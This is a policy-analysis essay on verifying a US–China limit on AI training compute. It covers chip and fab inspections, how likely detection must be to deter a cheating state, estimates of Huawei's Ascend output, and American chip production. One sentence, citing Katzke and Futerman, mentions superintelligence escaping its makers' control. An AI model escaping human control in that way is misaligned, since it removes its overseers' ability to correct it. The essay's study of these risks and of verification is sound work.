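Inspectors can count only the chips produced after they arrive, and they depend on the producer's records for earlier ones. Barnett judges tracking new production "considerably easier" than tracking chips that companies have already sold, and doubts that an opening declaration would be complete for several reasons. Smuggled chips have no formal paperwork. Governments that expect an agreement might stockpile chips before it begins. Governments may also refuse to declare chips in military data centers, and even one that declared everything would struggle to prove it to a rival.

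The opening declaration would need to cover parts as well as finished chips. *Huawei's AI chip production reportedly faces a critical shortage of high-bandwidth memory*, a Decoder article on an analysis by SemiAnalysis, reports that Huawei relied on stockpiled chips, made by TSMC before export controls tightened, while shipping hundreds of thousands of AI processors. The article reported that the stockpile was expected to last less than nine more months. An estimate of Huawei's output based on SMIC's wafers would have been far too low. A hidden stockpile of memory would cause a similar problem, because a fab could use it to finish secret chips without buying more.

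Scher and colleagues respond with a long list of search methods. Investigators would collect several years of sales records from chip companies, including Huawei, and from the firms that build servers. They would infiltrate smuggling networks and pay owners to hand over their chips, including broken ones that someone might repair. They would start with the largest sites. An appendix to the draft suggests that authorities could register clusters of 10,000 H100s or more on the first day and clusters of 1,000 within ten days, but that clusters of 16 would take until the second year, well past the draft's 120-day deadline.

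This would probably find most chips whose owners had no government protecting them. Chips hidden by a government would be harder to find. Scher and colleagues expect that even classified programs bought their chips through traceable channels, which is plausible for Nvidia chips but much less so for Huawei chips that went straight from the factory to the Chinese military. They concede that gathering declared chips into monitored sites may not give enough assurance if a country deliberately undermines the process, and they rely on intelligence and short-notice inspections to provide the rest.

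How much untraced chips matter depends on the limit set on training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would leave around a million chips unaccounted for worldwide, which gives a rough maximum for the largest hidden cluster. Scher and colleagues argue that old chips will still matter as new ones are made, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the world's total. A hidden stock of 50,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10^24 operations in less than a day, and could still do so in five years if the chips kept working. To reach a limit of 10^27 operations, the same stock would need about a year and a half.

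### Permission to enter

Monitoring chip production depends on governments agreeing to let foreign inspectors into some of their most sensitive factories. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments would agree, and imagine political will comparable to the American response to the September 11 attacks, but worldwide. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility, and acknowledge that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems could stop verification before any technical limit did.

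Some intrusion is hard to avoid, since counting wafers and working dies reveals a fab's yield. Inspectors could learn less by staying at the gates of the packaging and memory plants, where they would see finished parts but not manufacturing methods. But they would then be less likely to notice dies going to a secret packaging line. Rival governments could reasonably disagree about whether to accept that compromise.

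Under the treaty draft, a fab that inspectors cannot track has to stop making AI chips, so refusal at least has a consequence. In principle, the other side would then no longer need to know what the fab could produce. But the rule would be difficult to apply to SMIC, which, according to SemiAnalysis, makes processors for Huawei's phones with the same generation of technology as its AI chips. China would be very reluctant to close those production lines. If it kept them running for phones alone, inspectors would have to go inside to check that they were not also making AI chips.

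## The case that mutual uncertainty evens out the bargaining

Beijing might be more willing to let inspectors into SMIC if Washington opened TSMC's Arizona plant and American data centers in return. On this view, neither government may ever be able to confirm that the other has no hidden chips, so both would enter the talks under suspicion. Each could offer access that the other wanted, which would give both a reason to accept even partial checks.

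No published work appears to make this argument outright. Daley comes closest, describing an agreement in which the United States and China accept limited monitoring of large training runs because both want warning of what the other is doing. But Daley assumes this shared interest rather than deriving it from the two sides' doubts about each other. According to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's 2026 book, *Enemies in Agreement*, uncertainty can help adversaries agree to arms control, but that uncertainty comes from changes of leadership or social unrest, not from hidden weapons.

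Bargaining theory supplies some of the missing reasoning. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* describes a tradeoff, identified by Thomas Schelling, between rivals' shared gains from cooperating and each one's wish for the best possible terms. If only one government is under suspicion, it has to give access and gets none back, but if both are, they can trade access and neither has to accept that it is the less trustworthy one. Doubt could also make agreement harder, since a government that expects its rival to hide chips has a reason to hide some itself. The outcome depends partly on whether a government would gain from cheating.

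### How likely detection has to be

Suppose a government measures everything against what it would get by complying. If it cheats and nobody finds out in time, it gains G, perhaps a lead in AI. If the other side does find out in time, it loses L, perhaps because the agreement collapses and the race resumes. When p is the chance of timely detection, cheating is worth on average

(1 − p)G − pL

Cheating does not pay if this is zero or less, which happens when

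p ≥ G/(G + L)

Detection is timely only if the other side can still respond. Daley notes that inspectors provide information but no warning if they discover a forbidden training run after the developers have finished the model and copied it.

Suppose State A would gain 1 by cheating undetected and lose 3 if caught, while State B would gain 3 and lose 1. A 25 percent chance of detection is enough to deter State A, but deterring State B takes a 75 percent chance.

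| Chance of timely detection | State A (G = 1, L = 3) | State B (G = 3, L = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for both | Cheating costs 1 on average | Cheating gains 1 on average |
| 30% for A, 80% for B | Cheating costs 0.2 | Cheating costs 0.2 |
| 10% for both | Cheating gains 0.6 | Cheating gains 2.6 |

If each state has a 50 percent chance of being caught, the treaty looks perfectly fair, but B still cheats. If the chance is 30 percent for A and 80 percent for B, A is much harder to catch, yet neither would profit by cheating. If the chance is 10 percent for both, they are equally ignorant about each other and neither has an information advantage, but the limit would not restrain them in practice.

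An agreement has to give each country a high enough chance of being caught cheating to deter it. If domestic fabs make Chinese cheating harder to detect than American cheating, that difference would ruin the agreement only if the chance of catching China fell too low to deter it. Even if both countries were equally unsure whether the other was cheating, the agreement would fail if either chance of detection was too low.

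Nobody knows the real values of G and L. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives an example in which two countries, one six months behind the other, agree to pause AI development. Each country gets 2.5 from cooperating, 3.2 from a secret advance that goes unanswered, and 1.0 if the other side catches it and the race resumes. G is therefore 0.7 and L is 1.5, which gives a threshold of about 32 percent. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the exact figure means little, but the example shows that a fairly low chance of detection could be enough to deter cheating.

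This is a much weaker standard than certifying absence. With a 32 percent chance of detection, the agreement holds because the watched government decides that cheating isn't worth the risk. If it cheated anyway, it would succeed 68 percent of the time. Washington would have to be very sure of its estimate of Beijing's payoffs to rely on that. Reducing the chance of successful cheating to 10 percent would take about six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause. At the monitoring cost Gan assumes, the most monitoring that both countries would pay for would catch cheating only about half the time.

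False alarms would raise the threshold, because a government that might be punished even if it complies has less reason to comply. If a compliant state ran a 10 percent risk of a false accusation that cost it the full L, deterring A would require a 32.5 percent chance of detection, and deterring B would require 77.5 percent. The unexplained gap at Megaspeed suggests that chip counts could easily produce such accusations.

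L also depends on the other side acting on what it finds. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), in a paper critical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to respond seriously to violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If a government responded to only half the violations it detected, its chance of detecting them would have to double to deter cheating equally well. Deterring A would then take a 50 percent chance of detection, and no amount of monitoring could deter B.

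A government might also hold back because the response is too dangerous. In one version of Gan's example, an unrestrained race carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe. At first, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart its program, so its threat to restart would not be credible.

The terms of an agreement can reduce G. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares possible agreements by how much the first side to defect would improve its chance of winning the race. It concludes that well-designed verification would probably make an agreement more stable by making it harder for a defector to build a large lead.

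### Why equal rivals have less time to respond

In Gan's model, equally matched governments find agreement harder, which complicates the argument that mutual uncertainty helps by putting the two sides on an equal footing. A follower that secretly resumes development needs time to overtake the paused leader, and the leader has only that long to notice and respond. In the main example, the leader has 12 months at the start. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret program launched two years in would need less than six months. After about month 19, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost the two governments more than the agreement is worth to them.

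A follower with as much compute as the leader, but six months behind, would need only 4.4 months to catch up from the start. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and the two countries would not pay for that unless monitoring became cheaper. If they were also equal in capability, a secret advance would immediately put the country that cheated ahead. An agreement could then work only if a short lead were not decisive.

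Unequal stakes can make cooperation last longer. In Gan's main example, each country gets half of the strategic control at stake. If the leader expected 55 percent instead, the follower would have less to lose by cheating, and cooperation would last only until about month 11. If the leader expected 45 percent, it would last until about month 26. This result assumes that the follower always has a full year to respond to a secret advance by the leader. That assumption favors terms that leave the follower with more to lose.

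### What else inspectors would learn

Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but not the secrets it might expose. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, use those secrets to explain why rivals seldom agree to limit arms, even though arms races are expensive and limits should save them money. Letting inspectors go anywhere could remove the fear of cheating that is usually blamed for this, but states refuse because inspectors would also see things that could help an enemy.

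Monitoring must therefore be likely enough to expose cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If one side needs more access to be reassured than the other can safely give, no agreement is possible. In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections revealed only compliance, rivals could always reach an agreement, and monitoring would never have to be perfect. This supports the view that partial checks can be enough.

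Iraq in the 1990s shows how the two requirements can conflict. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, but it continued to obstruct inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that protected him. Inspectors needed access to these places because Iraq could have hidden weapons work there. But the United States was also trying to have Saddam overthrown, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with plotters. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. If China refused to let inspectors into a fab, its reasons would be similarly unclear.

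In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that can both arm themselves and monitor each other. The states can reach an agreement even if one is more tempted to cheat or harder to catch, because the terms can give the more tempted state a larger share of the benefits. But they reach no agreement if inspections would expose too much about either one. Making access reciprocal is fairer but doesn't reduce this risk, and two governments with dangerous secrets may have more trouble agreeing than a pair in which only one has them.

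### Secrets in fabs and data centers

Some technologies are easier to inspect safely than others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, studied 24 military technologies and identified two features that affect this. One is how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The other is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how much else inspectors would see. Inspectors have to enter a nuclear plant to learn what it is making, but they learn little there about the rest of a country's forces, so many states have admitted them.

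Vaynman and Volpe place technologies that do badly on both, such as drones and cyber weapons, in a "dead zone" where states have almost never reached agreements. They expect AI to fall there too. Military AI systems will probably look like civilian ones, and an inspector would need access to their inner workings to tell the difference.

This pessimism applies less to a chip count, since undeclared chips violate the agreement whatever they run. Vaynman and Volpe's data also exclude components such as microprocessors and the means of producing them, so they did not test whether an agreement on chips or fabs could work. But they note that most of the technologies they excluded would be hard to distinguish and widely used, which is a reason to doubt that it could.

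Counting chips would still reveal secrets, but different ones at fabs than at data centers. Inspectors inside SMIC would see its yield and which machines were holding back production. Washington, which is trying to slow China's chip industry with export controls, could use this knowledge to choose its next restrictions. Beijing would have good reason to fear that, just as Iraq feared what inspectors might pass on to plotters.

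Daley warns that monitors checking a training run in a data center could learn how quickly a country can mobilize its compute, which sites support national security work and how a leading laboratory organizes its research. An inspector who only counted racks would learn much less, but could not verify what the chips were doing.

China might therefore have more to lose from inspections of its fabs, and the United States from inspections of its leading laboratories' data centers. If so, exchanging identical access could be quite unequal. The two governments might do better to trade different kinds of access or agree on narrower inspections.

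In the 1980s, the tradeoff Coe and Vaynman describe, between verifying compliance and protecting military secrets, stalled American and Soviet talks on intermediate-range missiles. The negotiators then limited what inspections would reveal. They dropped a proposal for inspections anywhere at any time and equipped one missile plant with a sensor that could recognize a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Counting finished chips as they leave packaging plants would be a similar compromise.

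Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more optimistic about data centers. They expect a project to build superintelligence to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the wider economy, as nuclear programs are. This would be true of a government project at a dedicated site, but much less so of companies that use the same chips to train frontier models and serve customers.

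### How demands for proof increase suspicion

Daley argues that the conflict between reassurance and secrecy can get worse over time. A government that fears espionage restricts what monitors may see. The other government then becomes less sure of compliance, and the agreement's opponents in that country use this doubt to demand stronger proof, as critics of a nuclear test ban did. Stronger proof requires more access, which makes the first government fear espionage more.

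Better monitoring technology could make agreement harder, because AI systems that could find a violation in a small amount of data could also find other secrets in it. Routine reports on chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of outages might show how reliable a country's computing is. The other side could also store the data and analyze it years later with better systems. A cautious government would judge each request for access by the worst that could come of it.

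When both governments are unsure, critics in the United States and China could each cite the other country's restrictions as a reason to demand more access there and grant less at home. Each side would then have a reason to ask for more than the other could accept.

Daley proposes ways to slow this process. In this proposal, monitoring systems would separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected government would be able to check what monitors collected and kept. American and Chinese experts could also test the methods together before their governments commit to negotiating positions. Daley calls it conjecture that such systems could protect secrets from a hostile state, and does not expect them to end the problem.

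### What leaders and laggards want

The argument so far assumes that both governments want a limit and worry only about enforcing it. Daley thinks even an exchange of warnings, which would restrict neither side's development, depends on three conditions: both governments expect development to continue, neither believes that a small, temporary lead would become a lasting monopoly, and having to catch up in an emergency would be worse than giving up secrecy. If a large enough lead in AI would be permanent and decisive, the country behind might welcome warnings, but the leader would have no reason to give them. The leader's doubts about the other side's chips would not change this, because it would expect to win anyway.

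The country that is behind may also refuse, because an agreement that stops development would keep it behind. Vaynman and Volpe observed in 2023 that China seemed unwilling to consider arms control until it had caught up with the United States. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes the goals of disarmament, stability and advantage, and finds that policymakers have usually pursued several of these at once, as the Nixon administration did in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses. The leading country might therefore accept a limit that preserved its lead, while the country behind might accept a different one that gave it time to catch up.

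Katzke and Futerman dispute the assumption that a leader would want to win the race. They reason that if superintelligence could defeat a great power's armed forces, building it could provoke an attack by rivals, and the system could escape its makers' control or give a few people unchecked power at home. A government that understood this would prefer mutual restraint to victory, and would race only if it expected others to. In the detection model, G would then be negative, and even a small chance of being caught would be enough to deter cheating. Partial checks would only have to reassure each side that the other was not racing.

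This is the most favorable case for the view that mutual uncertainty helps, but it depends on both governments accepting Katzke and Futerman's account of the danger. A US congressional commission recommended in 2024 that Congress fund a program like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence first. Even governments that accepted that account could end up racing if each suspected the other had already started. Checks that left a million chips unaccounted for on each side might not remove that suspicion.

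## How much AI computing power China can make, and how well outsiders can count it

Huawei designs most of China's AI chips and sells them under the name Ascend. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million of them in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, with the combined computing power of about 880,000 H100s. Although that is less than 4 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship, a government that hid a fifth of it could within a year break even the most permissive limit researchers have proposed.

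### The step that limits output

SMIC makes the compute dies. Its most advanced process in mass production, N+3, is in the 7-nanometer class and fits about half as many transistors into the same area as the TSMC process Nvidia is moving to. Wafer output is not the main constraint. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC's advanced lines would reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and that Ascend chips would need at most 20,000 of these.

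Yield is harder to judge. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) describes a teardown that found N+3 working in a Huawei phone processor, but expects low yields for the much larger dies in data center chips. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, yield drops exponentially as dies get bigger. In Epoch AI's example, a process that yields 70 percent on a phone die of 137 square millimeters would yield only 12 percent on a die of 800. The rule behind the example is

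yield = 0.7^(area ÷ 137)

Assuming the phone die yields 70 percent, the estimated yield is 18 percent for the dies of about 665 square millimeters in Huawei's 2025 flagship, the Ascend 910C, and 35 percent for the dies of about 400 square millimeters in the newer Ascend 950. Huawei probably made the newer dies smaller to raise the yield. The Ascend 950 estimate falls to about 23 percent if the phone die yields 60 percent and rises to about 52 percent if it yields 80 percent. An outsider who knew exactly how many wafers SMIC had processed could therefore still be wrong by a factor of two about the number of working dies.

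This matters less for now because Huawei has more processor dies than memory to go with them. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate that CXMT devoted about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at the end of 2025, and expect 30,000 by the end of 2026. They assume that 35 percent of the memory dies work and that 70 percent of those survive stacking, for an overall yield of about 25 percent. Ordinary memory is more profitable and gives over three times as much storage per wafer, so CXMT has little commercial reason to expand HBM production faster. The government could order it to do so. CXMT would then need more stacking equipment and better yields, but it already has the wafers.

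Rising prices are further evidence of the shortage. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Huawei had raised the price of one version of the Ascend 950 by 20 to 50 percent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). Packaging is less of a problem because Chinese firms have packaged chips for foreign companies for decades and can still buy many of the necessary tools abroad.

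Epoch AI reached its total of 1.5 million by working out where Huawei could get memory for each type of chip. The last column below shows Epoch AI's count of each chip multiplied by that chip's peak performance relative to an H100.

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 330,000 |
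| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese firm | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Half of the chips in this estimate contain no HBM. Epoch AI infers this partly from a purported photograph of the 950PR, in which the memory is too far from the calculating dies to be HBM. The substitute resembles phone memory, which CXMT makes in large quantities. It moves data more slowly than HBM, so Huawei intends the 950PR for the part of running a model that depends more on calculation than on memory.

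This is a serious problem for the plan to check a fab's declared output by counting memory. Inspectors who counted only HBM would miss every 950PR, and they would learn little from counting phone-type memory, since most of it goes into phones and computers. They would have to rely on counting dies and finished packages instead.

### Estimates for 2026

Published estimates of Chinese output in 2026 differ almost tenfold. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, put Huawei's output at 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents. The Substrate, a research publication, gave a central estimate of about 40,000 and a 90 percent range from 25,000 to 200,000.

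The B300 is a newer Nvidia chip than the H100, so these figures need converting to be compared with Epoch AI's. At 8-bit precision, a common format for AI calculations, a B300 performs about 4.5 × 10^15 operations per second, 2.3 times as many as an H100. Epoch AI's 880,000 H100-equivalents are therefore about 390,000 B300-equivalents, well above the top of both ranges. Converting at 4-bit precision instead can make Chinese output look about a third smaller, because an Ascend 950 is worth 0.22 of a B300 at 8-bit but only 0.15 at 4-bit.

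Most of the disagreement comes from what each estimate includes. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) bases its forecast on the dies and HBM that China can make domestically, and puts Chinese output at 1 to 2 percent of American production in 2026. In Epoch AI's breakdown, the chips with Chinese HBM come to about 53,000 B300-equivalents, slightly below the Institute for Progress's range and close to The Substrate's central figure. The rest of Epoch AI's total depends on foreign memory or on the slower substitute. A treaty would have to count those chips too, since they can be used for prohibited work wherever their memory came from.

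Even the estimate for Chinese HBM depends heavily on assumptions about timing. Epoch AI starts from the CXMT wafer figures that SemiAnalysis published, but treats them as the rate at the end of each year and allows five months for a wafer to become part of a finished chip. Those two adjustments cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM by a factor of four, from nearly a million chips to 240,000. Downing found in November that no Chinese company yet made HBM in volume, which suggests that even 240,000 could be too high.

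Estimates of past production have also changed a lot. In December 2025, *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, tested what would happen if Huawei made 800,000 AI chips that year. It called this a very aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimate. Epoch AI now gives 800,000 as its central estimate for 2025. The council's argument that Huawei would remain far behind Nvidia still clearly holds. If that estimate is right, though, an inspector relying on the highest public estimate at the time would have missed half the chips.

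Inside information doesn't give a reliable count either. Bloomberg's sources said in 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend line, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* explains that those projections included dies already in storage and Huawei's own guesses about yield. They were a sales plan, so nobody could use them to work out a fab's output.

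Estimates that cover only Huawei also leave out chips from competitors such as Cambricon. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* relays a Bloomberg report that Cambricon hoped to more than triple its output. If those 500,000 chips performed only as well as Cambricon's earlier ones, they would add about 130,000 H100-equivalents, as much as all of Huawei's Ascend chips with Chinese HBM. Cambricon may well miss the target, since it competes with Huawei for scarce memory and SMIC's production lines.

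Some of this uncertainty is about the future and will shrink once the year is over. But The Substrate's range is 175,000 B300-equivalents wide, or about 400,000 H100-equivalents. That is roughly four times the computing power a government would need to exceed even the most permissive proposed limit within a year. Public information is therefore too imprecise to verify a year's Chinese production for any of the proposed agreements.

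### China's total stock

ChinaTalk estimated the total computing power available to China in two ways. One article added up chips from every known source and got 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range from 1.8 million to 4.8 million. The other worked backward from the computing power Chinese companies would need to train their models and serve their users. The two researchers compared their totals only after finishing and found them nearly the same.

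The first article's breakdown shows how well outsiders know each part.

| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range | High end divided by low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 1.4 |
| Chinese production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 2.0 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million | 7.0 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 3.0 |

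Outsiders know the most about legal imports, as the argument about domestic fabs would predict. They know much more about Chinese production than about smuggling, even though no inspector has counted wafers. The author attributes this to company reports, and expects more detail from firms that are preparing to sell shares. For example, CXMT's filings indicate that about 99 percent of its 2025 revenue came from ordinary memory, which leaves at most around $90 million for HBM. That would have bought enough HBM for about 60,000 Ascend 950DTs at $15 a gigabyte, the price Epoch AI assumes for smuggled HBM.

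Companies publish these figures to attract investors and customers. A military program would have neither, and a government preparing to break a treaty could tell its chipmakers to stop publishing figures or to publish false ones. The narrow range of estimates for Chinese production therefore reflects how much China reveals when it has no particular reason to hide its output.

The agreement between the two methods offers limited reassurance. ChinaTalk would be "shocked" if its number were accurate far beyond the nearest order of magnitude. More importantly, both methods could miss a hidden cluster. The count of chips would omit any that a fab never reported, and an estimate based on the needs of public models would omit them too if they trained a secret model. The two totals could therefore match even if each left out 100,000 chips.

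More than a third of the total is in data centers outside China, which leaves about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside the country. The chips abroad would appear in other countries' declarations if those countries joined the agreement. One of ChinaTalk's readers pointed to a speech in which a Chinese official put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is 10^15 operations per second). That equals about 1.6 million H100s if the official was counting 16-bit operations, but only 800,000 if he or she was counting 8-bit operations. A treaty declaration would need to specify the format, because otherwise a government could report a true figure that made its stock look half as large.

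### The foreign inputs that remain

Until now, much of Huawei's output has left some trace abroad. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei stockpiled about 13 million stacks of HBM in the last few months of 2024, before American export controls took effect. The memory makers' sales figures set a rough upper limit on how many chips the stockpile could support, which Epoch AI estimates at 1 to 2 million. Huawei also obtained about $500 million worth of wafers from TSMC through another company, so TSMC recorded the wafers under the wrong customer's name.

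Epoch AI expects the stockpile of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to run out in 2026. Huawei will then depend on CXMT, XMC and whatever it can smuggle. Some of the smuggled memory is hard to trace even in principle. Wang and colleagues report that foreign firms ship HBM to China inside partly assembled modules, which Chinese companies take apart to reuse the memory.

Domestic production will also grow. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei might make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, according to Epoch AI, and 12 to 18 million in 2030 under an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory. If inspectors undercounted by 1 percent, they would miss about 1,200 H100-equivalents of the 2026 output from Chinese HBM, 10,000 in 2028 and 120,000 to 180,000 in 2030. Inspections with that error rate would nearly satisfy the strictest draft treaty in 2026 but could fail to satisfy the most permissive one in 2030.

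These projections may prove too low or too high. In December 2025 the Institute for Progress expected no Huawei chip to match Nvidia's H200 before the last quarter of 2027. In *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Ma (2026) reported that Huawei now expected its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. But an announced date is weak evidence of how many chips Huawei will make, especially when memory chips are in short supply.

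China still relies on foreign machines to make its advanced chips. SMIC's advanced production lines use ASML's DUV lithography machines, which SMIC pushes beyond their intended capabilities, according to American Affairs, a policy journal. ASML knows which machines it sold and to whom. Lithography machines also need spare parts and maintenance for as long as they run, so a manufacturer that services its machines can learn which ones are still working and roughly how heavily they are used. That information would help inspectors, and it would come from a company outside Beijing's control.

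China's reliance on foreign lithography machines may not last. In July 2026, The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reported that Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group was leading production of Chinese immersion DUV machines, the kind that advanced chips require, and planned to deliver them to major Chinese chipmakers before the end of the year. ASML's shares fell on the news, according to Semafor's *China demonstrates ability to overcome AI compute shortage*. But Liu (2026), in *China’s DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say*, reported that analysts saw no danger to ASML's dominance unless the United States intervened, and China still provided about 16 percent of ASML's sales in the first half of the year.

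A few unproven machines will not replace SMIC's imported ones soon, but none of them will appear in ASML's records.

Foreign toolmakers' sales offer other clues. Besi, a Dutch company that makes machines for bonding chips together, reported that China's share of its sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. Epoch AI treats this as a noisy sign that Chinese firms are preparing for new kinds of packaging. It could learn less about EV Group, whose machines matter even more to Huawei's plans, because EV Group is private and publishes no accounts. Treaty inspectors could ask the companies directly for those sales records if their home governments agreed.

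### Two tests of outside knowledge

A case from December 2025 gives some idea of whether outsiders would notice a secret fab. Reuters revealed that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, a type of machine that only ASML had produced commercially. The public learned of the project only after the prototype existed. *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026), a summary published by the Central European Institute of Asian Studies, concludes that Chinese EUV prototypes are most likely far from reliable or fully functional.

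The prototype is evidence that China can develop chipmaking equipment without the public knowing, but a working fab needs more space and staff than one machine in a laboratory. Reuters also found out about the prototype, which supports the view that people will talk about such projects. The news report does not show how much foreign intelligence services already knew.

Aishengna, the company behind the DUV machines, is a similar and perhaps more worrying case. *China's DUV shock* (Li, 2026) reports that it was founded in August 2023 with registered capital of 7 billion yuan, about $1 billion, yet describes it as little known three years later. The company had not hidden its existence, but outsiders had not understood what it was for. A list of declared fabs could likewise include a building whose purpose outsiders don't understand.

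In the second episode, in 2026, American officials suspected that one of ASML's EUV machines had reached China despite the ban on selling them there. ASML replied that it could account for all its machines. Inspectors could test that claim by visiting each machine and checking its serial number, because the machines are very large and ASML has sold a limited number of them to a handful of customers. If every machine were in place, the original suspicion would be wrong, though officials could still suspect that China had copied the design or obtained smuggled parts.

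No similar check exists for a machine built in Shenzhen. If American officials suspected that China had ten EUV machines instead of one prototype, only Chinese records could refute them, and the officials would have little reason to believe those records. Even good records do not prevent suspicion. In the ASML case, Washington had doubts about one EUV machine, although these machines are probably the most closely tracked equipment in the industry.

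Neither episode involved a secret fab, so they don't show how likely outsiders would be to find one. But they do suggest that the danger lies earlier in the supply chain. A government could develop and stockpile chipmaking machines in ordinary buildings for years, and outsiders might not have a good chance of noticing until it tried to use them.

### Training on Chinese chips

A hidden stock of Ascend chips would threaten an agreement only if someone could train a large model on them, and there was once some reason to doubt that anyone could. Epoch AI recounts that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, tried to train its R2 model on Ascends but could not complete a run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, and CEIAS reports that Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia chips for training.

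That preference is now a matter of cost and convenience. In 2026 Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company that also develops AI, trained a large model on domestic chips. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to power training runs. A government with a secret program could tolerate more failed runs than DeepSeek did, because its engineers could not return to Nvidia chips without leaving evidence.

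Weaker chips and software would slow such a program down, but how much this helps depends on the treaty's computing limit. Suppose a government hid 50,000 Ascend 950DTs, about a fifth of those that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make with Chinese HBM in 2026. Each has about half the computing power of an H100. If Huawei's software used only 20 percent of that power, half the rate assumed for Nvidia chips, the hidden chips would reach the strict draft's limit of 10^24 operations in a little over two days, but would need more than six years to reach 10^27.

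## Whether China could verify the United States

Beijing would have to account for far more chips than Washington would. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) forecast that the United States would produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026, against 62,000 to 160,000 from Huawei. If inspectors lost track of 1 percent of the American total, they would miss about 69,000, which is more than the low estimate of Huawei's output. In about six months, that many B300s could exceed even the most permissive limit researchers have proposed.

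"US production" is a misleading name for this figure, because the Institute for Progress counts every chip that an American company designs, wherever it is made, and TSMC makes the vast majority in Taiwan. *AI and the American Dream*, Feith's (2026) testimony to a Senate committee, gives the same number as "U.S. production" without explaining the term. Inspectors who visited every fab in the United States would find only a small part of the 6.89 million.

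### What American plants make

TSMC's first Arizona fab has been producing chips in volume since late 2024 on N4, a 4-nanometer-class process. The City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona* reports yields comparable to those in Taiwan. Much of the fab's output is unrelated to AI. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that the plant is making more than 100 million chips for Apple this year.

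TSMC's Fab 21 in Arizona also makes dies for Nvidia. In July, Saleem (2026) reported in *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* that the fab had produced some of the first dies for the GB300, a product built around the B300. The dies still had to go to Taiwan for CoWoS packaging before manufacturers could put them into servers.

Even a small allocation of wafers to Nvidia would matter. Each B300 uses two dies. If a wafer has room for 60 of these dies and 70 percent of them work, the middle of the range that the Institute for Progress considers likely, 1,000 wafers a month would make 252,000 B300s a year. That is well above the institute's highest figure for Huawei. Beijing would also have the same difficulty estimating yield that Washington has with SMIC. Across the likely range of 60 to 80 percent, those wafers could make 216,000 to 288,000 B300s.

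Packaging in Taiwan currently creates a foreign record of these dies, but that may end if packaging moves to Arizona. TSMC and the American packaging company Amkor agreed in June 2026 to expand advanced packaging there over ten years (Chen 2026, *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona*). According to DQ India's *TSMC reportedly fast-tracks US packaging plants for 2H26 construction, 2028 production*, TSMC's own two packaging plants in Arizona should start production by 2028. TSMC's second Arizona fab should begin volume production in the second half of 2027.

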